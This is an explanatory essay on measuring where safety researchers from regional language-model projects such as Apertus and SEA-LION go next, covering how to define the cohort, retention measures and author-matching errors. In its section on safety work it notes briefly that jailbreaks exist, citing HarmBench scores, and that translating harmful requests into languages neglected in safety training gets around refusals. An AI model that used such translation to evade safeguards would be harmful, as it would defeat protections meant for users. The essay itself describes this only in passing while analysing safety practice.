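# Where Safety Researchers from Regional AI Model Projects Go Next, and How to Find Out

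## What are regional model projects, and why ask where their safety researchers go?

A regional model project, also called a sovereign model project, is a team that builds a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) for one country, region or language group. It has public funding or a stated aim of national or regional independence. Singapore, Switzerland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all host at least one. Some people on these teams work on safety, which means trying to keep the model from behaving in harmful or unintended ways and testing whether it does. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, hire for the same skills and can usually pay more. A government that funds a regional model may therefore also be training staff for other employers.

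*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by leaders of the Swiss and Singaporean projects, counts a model as government-built when the state keeps strategic control over its development. The builder can be a ministry, a publicly funded institute, a state-owned company or a private firm the state can steer. The definition above is a little wider because it also includes private teams that declare a national purpose and answer to no ministry. Buying does not count as building, so Australia's twelve-month agreement with OpenAI, which creates no model team in Australia, falls outside the definition. Some cases are between the two. France and Germany have a partnership with the French AI company Mistral and the German software firm SAP to supply public administrations, and it is hard to say whether a Mistral engineer who has never worked on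 that contract works on a regional model project.

### Four projects and who employs their staff

A state research institute develops the Falcon models. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023), the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, launched the first large Falcon model in March 2023 and presented it as an advance in the UAE's "sovereign capabilities". Part of that early team has since left, but the institute kept developing the series. By February 2026 it included Falcon-H1, with 34 billion parameters (adjustable numbers learned in training), and an Arabic version further trained on about 161 billion tokens, or word fragments, of Arabic text.

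In South Korea, the employer is a conglomerate, LG. Its lab, LG AI Research, builds the EXAONE models and receives public support through a national contest. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that LG was one of three teams left after the August 2026 round.

Apertus belongs to two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026, and CSCS (2026) promises regular updates over the coming years. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that it has been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness.

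SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, comes from AI Singapore, a public programme. The government decided in late 2022 to build it. The team trained its first models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, from scratch. For versions 2 and 3, it took open models built elsewhere and trained them further on regional text. The largest had 70 billion parameters. Users in the region told the team that large models cost too much to run, so it made version 4 smaller, at 27 billion. That was the newest version Lu and colleagues described in February 2026. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia help build the data and train the models, so some of the people who work on SEA-LION are outside Singapore.

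What a departure means depends partly on the employer. Universities expect doctoral students and postdocs to move on, so a Swiss team will lose people on schedule even if nobody offers them more money. Someone who resigns from LG, by contrast, could probably have stayed. Lu and colleagues also point out that some countries rely on international talent. For a researcher who came from abroad to join a project, leaving may mean going home.

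### What the safety work consists of

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on the first Apertus models, shows in some detail what safety work looks like in a team of this kind. The team began by filtering toxic text and personal information out of the training corpus. They did this before training because Apertus is open-weight, so anyone can download the model and remove its refusals with a little more training, but no one can undo the earlier filtering. Toxicity and privacy filters probably do little about dangerous technical knowledge, though, so they address only part of the risk.

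A second job is building tests in local languages. The SEA-LION team found no good evaluation data for Lao or Khmer, and none for longer conversations in Malay or Tagalog, so it created its own benchmark, SEA-HELM. The work is slow because people who know the language have to localise the content. Using another language model as the judge is circular, since the judge would already need to be good at Khmer. Safety tests also leave out many languages. The Apertus team tuned its model for users in 149 languages, but the multilingual safety benchmark it used, LinguaSafe, covers 12. Within those 12, the 70-billion-parameter model did about as well in other languages as in English. Its scores for crime-related requests, where lower is better, ranged from 38 to 44, with English at 39. The remaining languages have no such scores, and translating a harmful request into a language that safety training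 neglected is a well-documented way around a model's refusals.

The team also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It assembles examples of requests and acceptable answers and adjusts the model towards them, which Lu and colleagues call time-consuming and labour-intensive. It also has to decide how readily the model should refuse, because a model that refuses too readily stops being useful. Hernández-Cano and colleagues settled for a balance and decided not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), reasoning that whoever deploys the model has to add safeguards anyway. Consistent with that decision, the larger Apertus model scored 10.3 on direct requests and 36.2 on jailbreaks in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests where a lower score is better.

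Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Apertus team did this through manual spot tests on topics such as weapons, medical disinformation, claims about private persons and propaganda in languages with little online text. The team saw room for improvement but no reason to delay the release. It also opened a public page where users can report bad outputs. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that in September 2026 the Swiss company Proton put Apertus 1.5 into its assistant Lumo, whose users can choose to send anonymised feedback to the researchers. That feedback is about answers in general, and it is unclear how much of it will concern safety.

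Almost none of the people doing this work have "safety" in their title. The Apertus contributions statement lists people under pretraining, pretraining data, post-training, evaluations, infrastructure, advisors and leadership. It has no safety heading, although the same document has a section on security and safety. Nineteen people are listed under evaluations, and eleven of them also appear under pretraining, pretraining data or post-training. The person who ran a toxicity test may therefore have spent most of the year on something else, so any rule for who counts as a safety researcher has to be based on the tasks people did.

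### Where they can go

People who leave can join a frontier lab, a national safety institute (a government-backed body that tests or studies advanced AI systems for risks), a startup, a university, or another local employer such as a bank or telecoms company. Any of these moves, including one to a frontier lab, can take them out of safety work. For example, someone who filtered toxic text for Apertus might be hired to make training runs faster.

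Researchers can also change employers without leaving the country, because frontier labs have offices in many countries. If a researcher in Zurich joined a frontier lab's office there, project retention (the share of a team still on the same project at a later date) would fall, but national retention (the share still working in the same country) would not. The project would have lost a researcher, and a newspaper might well report the move as a loss to an American company.

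### Why anyone would mind

Singapore has perhaps the clearest reason to ask where these researchers go. Lu and colleagues explain that SEA-LION was mainly meant to build capability. The state wanted people at home who knew how to train a language model, and the small first version existed largely so that they could learn. By that standard, much of what the public money bought is the skill of staff who can resign. Lu and colleagues argue that people build this skill through training runs, data pipelines and failures, so a country that delays will find it harder to catch up. They also warn that losing one lead architect can set a frontier model project back by months or even years. They base this warning on their judgement as practitioners, without a measured case, and they don't estimate the effect of losing someone who writes safety tests in Khmer. It seems plausible that this person would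 be harder to replace than a good engineer, since engineers can be recruited from anywhere.

Governments already spend money to recruit AI researchers. Korea offered each company in its contest about $1.4 million to hire them from overseas, though Kan and colleagues found that only one, the startup Upstage, accepted. The money was not specifically for safety researchers.

People who care about AI safety more than about any one country may instead want to know whether the skill stays in use anywhere. Suppose the Khmer specialist goes to a frontier lab and keeps doing the same work. Singapore loses her, but better Khmer safety in a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could reach more people than the same improvement in SEA-LION. Those three companies together hold 88% of the enterprise market for access to language models, according to a 2025 estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures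 that Lu and colleagues cite. If the lab puts her on English-language coding tools, Singapore and Khmer speakers both lose the benefit of her expertise. A record of her new employer's name would not distinguish the two cases.

### Brain drain and brain circulation

The pessimistic reading is usually called brain drain, a lasting net loss of skilled people from a country. *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (2025) traces the term to the 1960s through the 1980s, when at least 25,000 researchers left Britain and Canada for the United States. In 2000, for every 1,000 published researchers in Russia across all fields, 21.4 left the country and 12.7 came in, a net loss of 8.7. Counting only departures would have made the loss look more than twice as large. Even a prominent resignation from a model team is therefore not enough to show brain drain, since someone equally good may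 have arrived the same month.

Headcounts can also understate a country's loss, because the few people who leave may include many of its best. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility of Ukrainian scholars* (2026) reports that highly cited scholars were over-represented among those who moved abroad after the Russian invasion of 2022.

The hopeful reading is brain circulation, in which some of the people who leave later return, or keep working with colleagues at home, so that knowledge flows both ways. The phrase is in the title of a paper by Saxenian on India and China, which *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) cites. According to the Ukrainian study, Ukraine could benefit in the same way if universities and policymakers follow its recommendations to encourage return, stay in touch with the diaspora and let people hold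 posts in two countries at once. Whether it will is still unknown. There is a stronger claim about the Russian physicists, that continued collaboration with colleagues abroad softened the loss.

How far this applies to safety researchers depends, I think, on whether the new employer lets them share their work. Particle physicists use the same detectors and sign the same papers whoever employs them. But much of the work at a frontier lab is confidential and concerns unreleased models, so a former SEA-LION researcher there may have little she can share with her old team. A university or a national safety institute would probably let her share more. It also helps that many regional projects work in the open. The Apertus team publishes its data recipes, code and test suites, so someone who has left can keep using and correcting them if the new employer allows it.

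No published study appears to have tracked safety researchers from regional model projects into their later jobs. The nearest evidence covers AI researchers of every kind, whole national workforces, or, as with the Russian and Ukrainian figures above, scientists who mostly don't work on AI. Such figures can suggest how many people might move and where they tend to go, but they cannot give the rate for a few dozen people who filter data and write refusal tests in Zurich or Singapore. Their rate may well differ, because frontier labs want them more than they want most scientists and because the group is so small that three or four departures would change the percentage.

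## Who counts as a safety researcher, and what counts as a move?

Tracking where a team's safety researchers go starts with a list of their names. Where safety is only part of many people's jobs, as at Apertus, a generous list could be several times longer than a strict one. Any departure rate depends on who is on the list.

### Three ways to draw up the list

Searching for job titles such as "AI safety researcher" or "red team lead" is the quickest way to find safety researchers, and it probably works well enough at frontier labs, which have dedicated safety teams. It would miss most safety researchers at regional model projects, where such titles are rare. It would also turn up unrelated people, such as a "trust and safety" manager who moderates posts on a shopping site, and sorting the titles with software adds more errors.

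Job titles also vary by employer. Suppose someone tested SEA-LION for harmful answers as an "AI engineer" and now does the same job at a frontier lab as a "safety researcher". A search for "safety researcher" would find her but miss a colleague who stayed and is still an "AI engineer", so the resulting list would overrepresent people who left.

A second way is to take names from the contributions statement of a model report. This is closer to the work, but the headings can be too broad. An analyst who took everyone under evaluations in the Apertus statement would probably include some people who never worked on safety, and would miss anyone who filtered toxic text and appears only under pretraining data. The statement also leaves out people who joined after the report came out, and quite possibly people outside the core team, such as a Khmer speaker at a partner organisation who localised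 the test questions.

The third way is to look for people who have written safety papers. Papers are public and dated, but a lot of safety work at these projects never becomes a safety paper. Months of filtering may end up as a few paragraphs in a technical report. Companies often publish less than universities, so a comparison of LG with ETH Zurich would partly compare their publishing habits. Some co-authors only supervised or arranged the computing time. People who publish are also easier for a frontier lab to notice and easier to trace afterwards, so a list of authors may overstate how often safety researchers leave for such labs.

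### Deciding which papers are about safety

Anyone who identifies safety researchers by their papers needs a test for what counts as a safety paper. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) developed one in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* to measure how much safety research covers languages other than English. They reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the ACL, the main scholarly association for computational linguistics. They used a keyword filter to find papers containing "safe" or "safety". Annotators then sorted the papers under seven labels, and the team checked how far the annotators agreed.

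The second step was necessary because 28% of the papers the filter caught were false positives. At the same error rate, a list of 40 people built from keywords alone would include about 11 who do not belong. This is a rough estimate, since the 28% refers to papers and one person can write several.

The opposite error, leaving out people who should count, is harder to spot. The filter removes a paper on toxic comments in Tagalog if it never uses the word "safe", and careful reading of the remaining papers can't recover it. The choice of venues also excludes general machine-learning conferences, company blogs and most model reports. The Apertus report came out in September 2025, after the survey period ended, so nobody would have qualified through it. Yong and colleagues' main finding was that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention in the safety literature,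 and that the gap was growing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse their method on regional projects, because a list of authors taken from that literature would consist mostly of people who study English, with very few of the people a regional project hires for their Lao or Khmer.

The labels also raise a question of scope. One covers hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, mentions that the German developer Aleph Alpha recently described a way to prevent hallucinations in systems that look up documents before they answer. Under this label, the people who devised it are safety researchers, which fits a definition that includes unintended behaviour. Someone who worries mainly about AI-assisted weapons might object, with some justification, that this is ordinary product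 quality. It seems best to record the label beside each name, so that a reader can remove the hallucination specialists and see whether the result changes.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a later review focused on African languages and others with little training data, criticises several earlier surveys, including the one by Yong and colleagues, for not following a formal method with explicit research questions and written criteria for what to include and exclude. This is a fairly modest weakness in a survey of broad trends. It would matter much more in a cohort of 40 people (a fixed list of people whose later positions someone follows), because an analyst who quietly dropped three names after seeing where they had gone could change the answer. The criteria therefore have to be written down before anyone looks up where people went.

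### A rule that uses all three

From here on, a person counts as a safety researcher if a public record from before the cohort's starting date, such as a job description, model report or paper, names them and credits them with a specific task of preventing, testing for or studying harmful or unintended model behaviour. "Toxicity evaluation" is specific enough, but "evaluations" alone is too vague. Being an author of a paper about jailbreaks qualifies someone, but merely being listed among a model report's many authors does not. Later records don't count, so an engineer whose work was first described as safety in her new job is excluded.

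This rule still misses safety researchers whose tasks nobody wrote down, and on Apertus that could be most of them. An analyst should keep a second, broader list of everyone under the headings where safety work took place, which for Apertus are pretraining data, post-training and evaluations. The analyst can then calculate each rate for both lists. If the rates are similar, the definition matters less than it seemed to, but if they differ, readers need both.

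### Four changes to keep apart

When a colleague says that someone has left, at least four things may have changed.

- **Employer:** a different organisation employs the person.
- **Country:** the person does most of their work in a different country. Their citizenship and the location of the employer's headquarters don't matter here.
- **Sector:** the person moves between university, company, government and non-profit work.
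- **Topic:** the person stops working on safety, or starts again.

A postdoc who leaves ETH Zurich to build a customer chatbot at a Zurich bank changes employer and sector and stops working on safety, at least for now, but stays in Switzerland. A researcher who goes from AI Singapore to a national safety institute in London changes employer and country but keeps working on safety in the public sector. Recording both moves in a single column headed "left" would hide these differences.

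Topic is the hardest of the four to establish, and it also depends on the labels used. Someone who moves from studying jailbreaks to studying hallucinations is still in safety under Yong and colleagues' scheme, but would have left under a narrower one.

Several common situations don't fit a simple yes or no. The table gives one consistent way to record them.

| Case | Employer | Country | Sector | Topic | Has the person left the project? |
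|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a frontier lab's local office | Changes | Same | Changes if she came from a university | Needs checking | Yes |
| Adds a second affiliation | Main employer stays the same | Same | Same | Needs checking | No, while the project is still the main job |
| Finishes a PhD and takes a job elsewhere | Changes | Needs checking | Needs checking | Needs checking | Yes, marked as a scheduled end |
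| Goes on secondment | Same | May change for a time | May change for a time | Needs checking | No, unless the return date passes |
| Stays when the project's funding ends | Same | Same | Same | Often changes | Marked as "project ended" |

When a researcher works at a company's local office, the record needs to list both the company's headquarters and the place where the person works. If it listed only the headquarters, an analyst would wrongly count a researcher who stayed in Zurich as having moved to California.

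Double affiliations are common among senior academics. If a professor at EPFL also takes a part-time post at a company, her next paper may list both affiliations and make her look as though she has moved. If she is counted once per affiliation, a cohort of 40 people could have 45 destinations. The simplest solution is to record the job that takes most of her time and note the other one beside it. An additional post shouldn't automatically count as a loss, since the study of Ukrainian scholars recommended posts in two countries as a way to limit the damage from emigration.

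A PhD student who leaves the project when she graduates counts as a departure, but in a separate column from resignations. Otherwise, a Swiss university team could look worse at keeping people than LG, even if no Swiss researcher had ever resigned. Researchers can also change employers without leaving the project. Apertus belongs to two universities, so a student who finishes at EPFL and becomes a postdoc on the same model at ETH Zurich has not left.

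A secondment is a temporary loan of an employee to another organisation, during which the original employer keeps the contract. Suppose AI Singapore lends someone to a safety institute for a year. An analyst who checks in month six will find her at the institute, but one who checks in month thirteen may find her back at AI Singapore. A planned return date would distinguish the secondment from a permanent move, but often it won't be public.

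The last case already matters in South Korea, where the August 2026 round left three teams in the national contest. A researcher at an eliminated company may keep the same job and continue training the same models with the company's own money. Whether she is still "on the project" depends on whether the project means the state-backed entry or the series of models. Following the models makes more sense for as long as the company keeps developing them. If the company stops, the analyst should report "project ended" separately, because otherwise project retention would fall to zero even if nobody had resigned.

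### Cohere and Aleph Alpha: a new employer without a move

A merger can give a whole research team a new employer at once. On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a larger model developer in Toronto, announced plans to combine. Aleph Alpha counts as a regional model project because it sells language models to German public bodies and industry and presents them as a way to stay independent of foreign suppliers. Schwarz Digits, the digital arm of the German retail group that planned to put €500 million into the venture, promised a company "anchored in Germany and Canada" in its announcement, *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The plan still needed approval from shareholders and the authorities.

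Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the agreement on 16 September. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reports that the combined company will keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people across all roles. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will remain as a research centre. Samuel Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder and co-chief research officer, is to become chief research officer of Cohere. It is unclear whether he will work from Germany or Toronto.

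The merger does not appear to have closed by early December 2026, so strictly speaking no researcher has changed employer through it yet. In September the companies were still waiting for regulators and expected to finish later in the year. In early October Aleph Alpha presented a new model, Kolibri, under its own name, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). On 26 November Knauth (2026) still described the merger in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* as something the two companies had agreed, and added that it was in effect a takeover of Aleph Alpha.

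There seems to be no public account of what individual researchers have done since April. The best available evidence is the company's commitment to secure jobs, research and development in Germany, which Knauth reports alongside the German government's intention to buy a stake with special rights for a symbolic one euro. The company could keep that commitment in full even if particular researchers resigned and others replaced them. As reported, the commitment also doesn't mention safety research.

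Once the deal closes, Aleph Alpha's staff will work under a new owner, but those who carry on as before will not have changed country, sector or topic. They might even keep the same legal employer if Aleph Alpha survives as a German subsidiary. An analyst who compares only employers' names would instead conclude that the whole research staff had joined a foreign company on a single day. The error would look worse if the analyst counted Cohere as a frontier lab. That label is questionable for a company that specialises in business customers, but defensible because Riehl places Cohere among the leading labs. It is better to record the change as a "transfer by merger", exclude it from the departures, and keep following the same people. Anyone who resigns from the combined company six months later would count as an ordinary departure.

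These rules, like any measure of people's movements, don't show who decides what researchers work on. Managers in Toronto will presumably have a say in the Heidelberg researchers' work, and Germany may care about that as much as about where the researchers live.

### The measures

Project retention counts the cohort members still on the project, and national retention counts those still working in the country, with both divided by the same total. A destination share is the number of people at one kind of destination, such as frontier labs, divided by the whole cohort, everyone traced, or only the traced people who left. The analyst has to state which total they used for the destination share, and much of the disagreement over such figures comes from this choice.

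Departures per person-year is the number of people who left the project divided by the combined time that cohort members spent on it during the period. Someone who left after six months, for example, contributes half a person-year. The measure is useful when people joined at different times, and it distinguishes a team that lost people early from one that lost the same number late.

### Forty invented people

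A hypothetical cohort consists of 40 safety researchers on one model project. Two years after the starting date, an analyst looks for all of them. Ten are still on the project. Eight work for other employers in the same country, and two have joined its national safety institute. Four work for foreign frontier labs, two of them in a local office and two abroad. The analyst cannot trace the other 16. Of the 24 people traced, 14 have left the project.

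| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project retention among traced people | 10 / 24 | 42% |
| National retention among traced people | 22 / 24 | 92% |
| Frontier labs' share of traced leavers | 4 / 14 | 29% |
| Frontier labs' share of traced people | 4 / 24 | 17% |
| Frontier labs' share of the cohort | 4 / 40 | 10% |

The 22 people in the national figure are the ten on the project, the eight at other domestic employers, the two at the institute and the two in the frontier lab's local office.

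The three frontier-lab shares measure different things. The 29% is the share of traced leavers who went to frontier labs. The 10% is the share of the whole cohort confirmed to be at one, and it would rise if any of the 16 untraced people were too. The 17% is closest to the chance that a team member ends up at a frontier lab, but only if the untraced people resemble the traced ones, which is a large assumption. Including untraced people in the total also lowers the retention figures, because the analyst can confirm only 25% of the 40 as still on the project and 55% as still in the country.

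Calculating departures per person-year also requires dates. If the 14 traced leavers all left after one year, they contributed 14 person-years and the ten who stayed contributed 20, so the rate is 14 / 34, or about 0.41 departures per person-year. If they all left after six months, the rate is 14 / 27, or 0.52. If they all left after eighteen months, it is 14 / 41, or 0.34. Project retention after two years is 42% in all three cases, although the leavers worked three times as long in the eighteen-month case as in the six-month case.

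From the same table, one newspaper could print "Foreign AI giants take nearly a third of departing safety researchers" and another "Nine in ten AI safety researchers stay in the country". The data support both headlines, as long as the newspapers specify that the figures cover only traced people. The headlines differ partly because the first gives a share of leavers and the second a share of everyone traced. The two people in the local office also count as lost to a foreign company in the first headline but as having stayed in the second, because they are still in the country.

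Neither headline figure shows how many people still work on safety, which may be what a reader cares about. Suppose the eight people at other domestic employers now build chatbots for banks and telecoms companies, and everyone else traced still works on safety. Then 14 of the 24, or 58%, still do safety work in the country. National retention is still 92%, but that figure includes the eight people who no longer work on safety.

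With numbers this small, tracing one more person can noticeably change the percentages. If the analyst finds another leaver and she is at a frontier lab, the labs' share of traced leavers rises from 29% to 33% (5 of 15), and their share of the cohort rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Neither newspaper could justify the phrase "brain drain" with this evidence, because a cohort leaves out new arrivals. If the project hired five safety researchers from abroad during those two years, none of them would appear in the table.

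## What can author lists show?

The easiest way for an analyst with a list of names to find out where those people went is to look at their later papers. Most papers list each author's affiliation (their institution), so nobody has to answer a survey. OpenAlex, a free database from the nonprofit OurResearch, links papers to authors and institutions, so an analyst can trace thousands of careers with little work. However, this method only works for people who keep publishing, and people who leave for companies often publish less.

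### From names to moves

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect the team's model reports, dataset papers and safety papers, including revised versions.
2. List every author once, and copy down any role label.
3. Match each author to a record in OpenAlex. A record is an identifier with a set of papers attached to it, and the team's own report should be among them.
4. Put the affiliations on those papers in date order.
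5. Compare each person's affiliation at the starting date with the latest one, and code any change of employer, country or sector.

The last two steps need a rule for people who list two institutions and another for deciding when a new institution means a new job. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, which reconstructs 157,470 careers from OpenAlex, uses the first institution listed and records a move when the same new institution comes first on two papers in a row. This keeps a short research visit from counting as emigration, but it makes moves appear late. In one of the study's examples, a scientist was a postdoc in Seoul from 2014 to 2018, but his reconstructed career has him starting there in November 2015, at least ten months late. With the same delay, a safety researcher who left a project after fifteen months would still seem to be there at a two-year check.

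### DeepSeek's 356 authors

Probably the fullest published example is a study of DeepSeek, a private AI company in Hangzhou. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the names listed on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex. The study covers only one model team. It includes data annotators and business staff as well as researchers, and it doesn't single out anyone who worked on safety. It is also doubtful whether DeepSeek counts as a regional model project, since it could equally be called a Chinese rival of the frontier labs.

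Zegart and Johnston published their first results in April 2025. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, on the models V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Authors without one | 22 (10%) | 85 (24%) |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 | 145 |
| The same, as a share of authors with a known affiliation | 55% | 54% |
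| The same, as a share of all authors | 50% | 41% |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 | 80 |

The Hoover Institution's summary presents the findings as stable, with over half of the researchers never having held an affiliation outside China, which is true of the authors with a known affiliation. For the whole team, the share could be from 41%, if all 85 untraced authors have worked abroad, to 65%, if none has. In April 2025 the same calculation gave a narrower range, from 50% to 60%. Between the two studies, the author pool grew by 133 people and the number without a known affiliation grew by 63, so the method missed almost half of the growth. The untraced authors are probably junior, since the ten people in the first study with an OpenAlex profile but no institution averaged 4.4 publications each.

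The update also reports that 70.3% of internationally mobile contributors "ended up in China". Everyone in the sample had worked on a DeepSeek paper, so a high figure was close to guaranteed, and it is not a rate of return. A researcher who trained in Beijing and then moved to Google in California would count as a returnee after joining DeepSeek, but would never enter the data if they stayed at Google. The other 29.7% are harder to explain, because DeepSeek credited them as authors but their recorded careers end in another country. Some may have left the company for jobs abroad, others may hold a second post, and some of the records are almost certainly wrong.

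The denominator of the 70.3% is also unclear. No whole number of people makes up 70.3% of the obvious group, the 126 authors with a known affiliation who had not spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

Most of the study concerns what people did before DeepSeek. For example, of the 49 authors with a US affiliation in the first version, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. This helps American policymakers who want to know where DeepSeek's staff trained. Finding out where they went next requires a cohort, such as the 86 people listed as authors on the company's first paper in January 2024, and a search for each of them in 2026. The same data would allow that, within the limits of the matching.

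The update's finding about the "Key Team" comes closest to a measure of retention. In April 2025, 31 people had been authors on all five papers, and in June 2026, 31 had been authors on all seven. But DeepSeek also lists people who have left, so the matching counts don't mean that all 31 stayed with the project. The January 2026 version of its R1 report marks one of the original 31 as no longer on the team.

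### Records that mix up different people

According to Zegart and Johnston, 15 of DeepSeek's authors were affiliated with American institutions in 2025, including Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and the healthcare company Health First. The study links the authors to 65 American institutions over their whole careers, and at least eleven of these are hospitals, medical centres, clinical research firms or drug companies. Some AI researchers work in medicine, but it is much less likely that someone credited on a DeepSeek model report was employed by a children's hospital in Boston at the time.

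The founder, Liang Wenfeng, is the easiest case to check. Zegart and Johnston put him in a small group whose careers moved between China and the United States several times. His short biography in the online directory labindex.pages.dev lists two engineering degrees from Zhejiang University, in 2007 and 2010, and then High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund he co-founded and ran. It lists no American university or employer. A short biography could leave out a visit, but repeated moves would be hard to fit into that career. His publication record probably includes papers by at least one other Wenfeng Liang.

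DeepSeek's own lists allow a broader check. Zegart and Johnston name at least nine authors whose careers, as coded, end outside China or never included time there. They cite three as examples of people who moved from China to the United States and stayed. Another four "appear to have not studied, trained, or worked in China at all", which is odd for people on the author list of a company in Hangzhou. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts an asterisk beside authors who have left the team, and it lists all nine without one. One or two may work from abroad, and the company may have missed some departures. Even so, these nine probably account for almost a third of the 30 authors whom the study places outside China.

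Such errors arise because two papers with the same name on them may have different authors. Chinese names are especially hard to tell apart in Latin letters, because without their characters and tones, names that look quite different in Chinese can share one spelling. Software can also use clues such as co-authors, subject and institution, but a DeepSeek report provides few of these, because it lists around 200 people together without a university or department for any of them. If the software wrongly matches two people, it merges them into one record, and a single person seems to have moved between their employers. An analyst can introduce the same error by searching for a name and choosing the wrong record. Zegart and Johnston don't explain how they chose between people with the same name.

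Initials make it even harder to identify people. Fourteen of the 194 people on the January 2026 list appear without a full first name. One of the four authors who supposedly never worked in China is known only by two initials and the surname Wang, and the study places this person at a university in Mainz.

A database can also split one person into two records, often after a move, because the researcher's institution and co-authors have changed. The old record then ends, so the researcher seems to have stopped publishing and the move is hidden. Merging two people's records causes the opposite error, showing a move that never happened.

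The merged records, if anything, strengthen Zegart and Johnston's main finding. A namesake abroad can make someone who never left China look mobile, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55%. But the merged records weaken the claim that authors with American experience are the most accomplished in the group. A record that combines two or three people has more citations than any of them would have alone and is more likely to include an American institution, so merging could by itself produce much of that pattern.

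In a cohort of 40 safety researchers, wrongly recording three as having moved abroad would lower measured national retention by 7.5 percentage points. But an analyst can check 40 people by hand. They can start from the author record attached to the team's own report, make sure the subjects and co-authors fit, and confirm every apparent move on a personal website or staff page.

For large groups, *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) describes a more careful automatic method. Yan and Ni linked 310,303 American professors to OpenAlex. For each professor, their software collected records with the same surname, about eight on average, and scored them on name, institution and discipline. It accepted the best record only if the score was high enough and clearly ahead of the second best. About 81% of the professors were matched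 this way. The match rate would probably be lower for a regional model team, since professors tend to have long publication lists and Yan and Ni already knew each one's university and department. The unmatched people belong in the untraced column, and a study that reports no untraced people has probably accepted some bad matches.

### How leavers disappear

Cleaning rules can remove the people a study of departures is meant to find. The Indian study keeps only researchers with 10 to 200 papers. Following earlier studies, it sets the lower limit partly to exclude people who leave research early and partly to have enough affiliations to reconstruct a career. Those reasons make sense in a study of scientific careers, but the limit would exclude a postdoc with six papers who left SEA-LION for a frontier lab.

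A second rule in the same study discards any paper that appears after an unusually long gap, defined as more than three standard deviations above the author's average interval between papers. The rule is meant to keep such gaps from distorting the career history. If a researcher with a long list of papers, published about every four months, joined a company and then published nothing for two years, the rule could remove her next paper, the first to list her new employer.

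Of the 97,308 researchers in the study who began their careers in India, 27.8% moved abroad at least once, and 73% of those who moved had no recorded return. The study covers every field and gives no separate figures for AI or safety. It treats the 73% as an upper limit on permanent emigration, because some recent movers will still come back. The 27.8% applies only to people who published enough to stay in the data. Neither figure is much of a guide to researchers who left both India and academic publishing early in their careers.

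Yan and Ni go further and exclude exits from academia. They count a move only when none of a professor's employers in one year appear in the next, which is a sensible way to avoid counting part-time appointments as job changes. They found 11,535 professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. They wanted to know whether moving to another university makes professors more productive (mostly it doesn't), so they didn't need to count moves to companies. Applied to a Swiss model team, the same rules would miss every move to a frontier lab.

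Even without such rules, people who join companies become harder to find in author lists. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to confidential US Census data on jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, whether or not they kept publishing. After a permanent move from a university to industry, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all, but they obtained many more patents.

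With a fall that large, researchers would take much longer to meet a rule that requires two papers. A researcher who used to publish three papers a year would publish about one after an average fall. She would need about two years at her new employer to produce two papers, compared with eight months at her old pace. Someone who started at one paper a year would need almost six years, and might have changed jobs again by then.

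The lower publication rate in companies also skews any count of where people are now. Suppose 40 former colleagues are split evenly between universities and companies. If 80% of the university group publish in a given year and the company group's rate is 30 points lower, at 50%, the analyst finds 16 people in universities and 10 in companies. Universities then seem to employ 62% of the group instead of 50%. The gap is much larger in Akcigit and colleagues' data. By 2019, industry employed 68% of the AI researchers they followed but produced only about 32% of AI papers.

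These figures cover AI researchers in general, and only in the United States. Safety researchers might be an exception, since some companies publish safety work more readily than work on training methods. But the data end around 2021, and frontier labs have probably become more secretive since. Akcigit and colleagues' method is hard to copy elsewhere because it depends on government records that few outsiders can use. Even with those records, they could match only 63% of paper-author pairs.

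### What model reports add

Model reports can fill some of these gaps, because they sometimes describe what people did and whether they are still there. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and 176 others. A paragraph on the core group credits people with specific work, such as the reinforcement learning method, the rewards for code and maths tasks, data labelling and the training system. It credits nobody with safety work, although the report includes a safety evaluation and a discussion of jailbreaks. This author list would not qualify any of the 194 people under the rule that a public record must connect a named person with a specific safety task.

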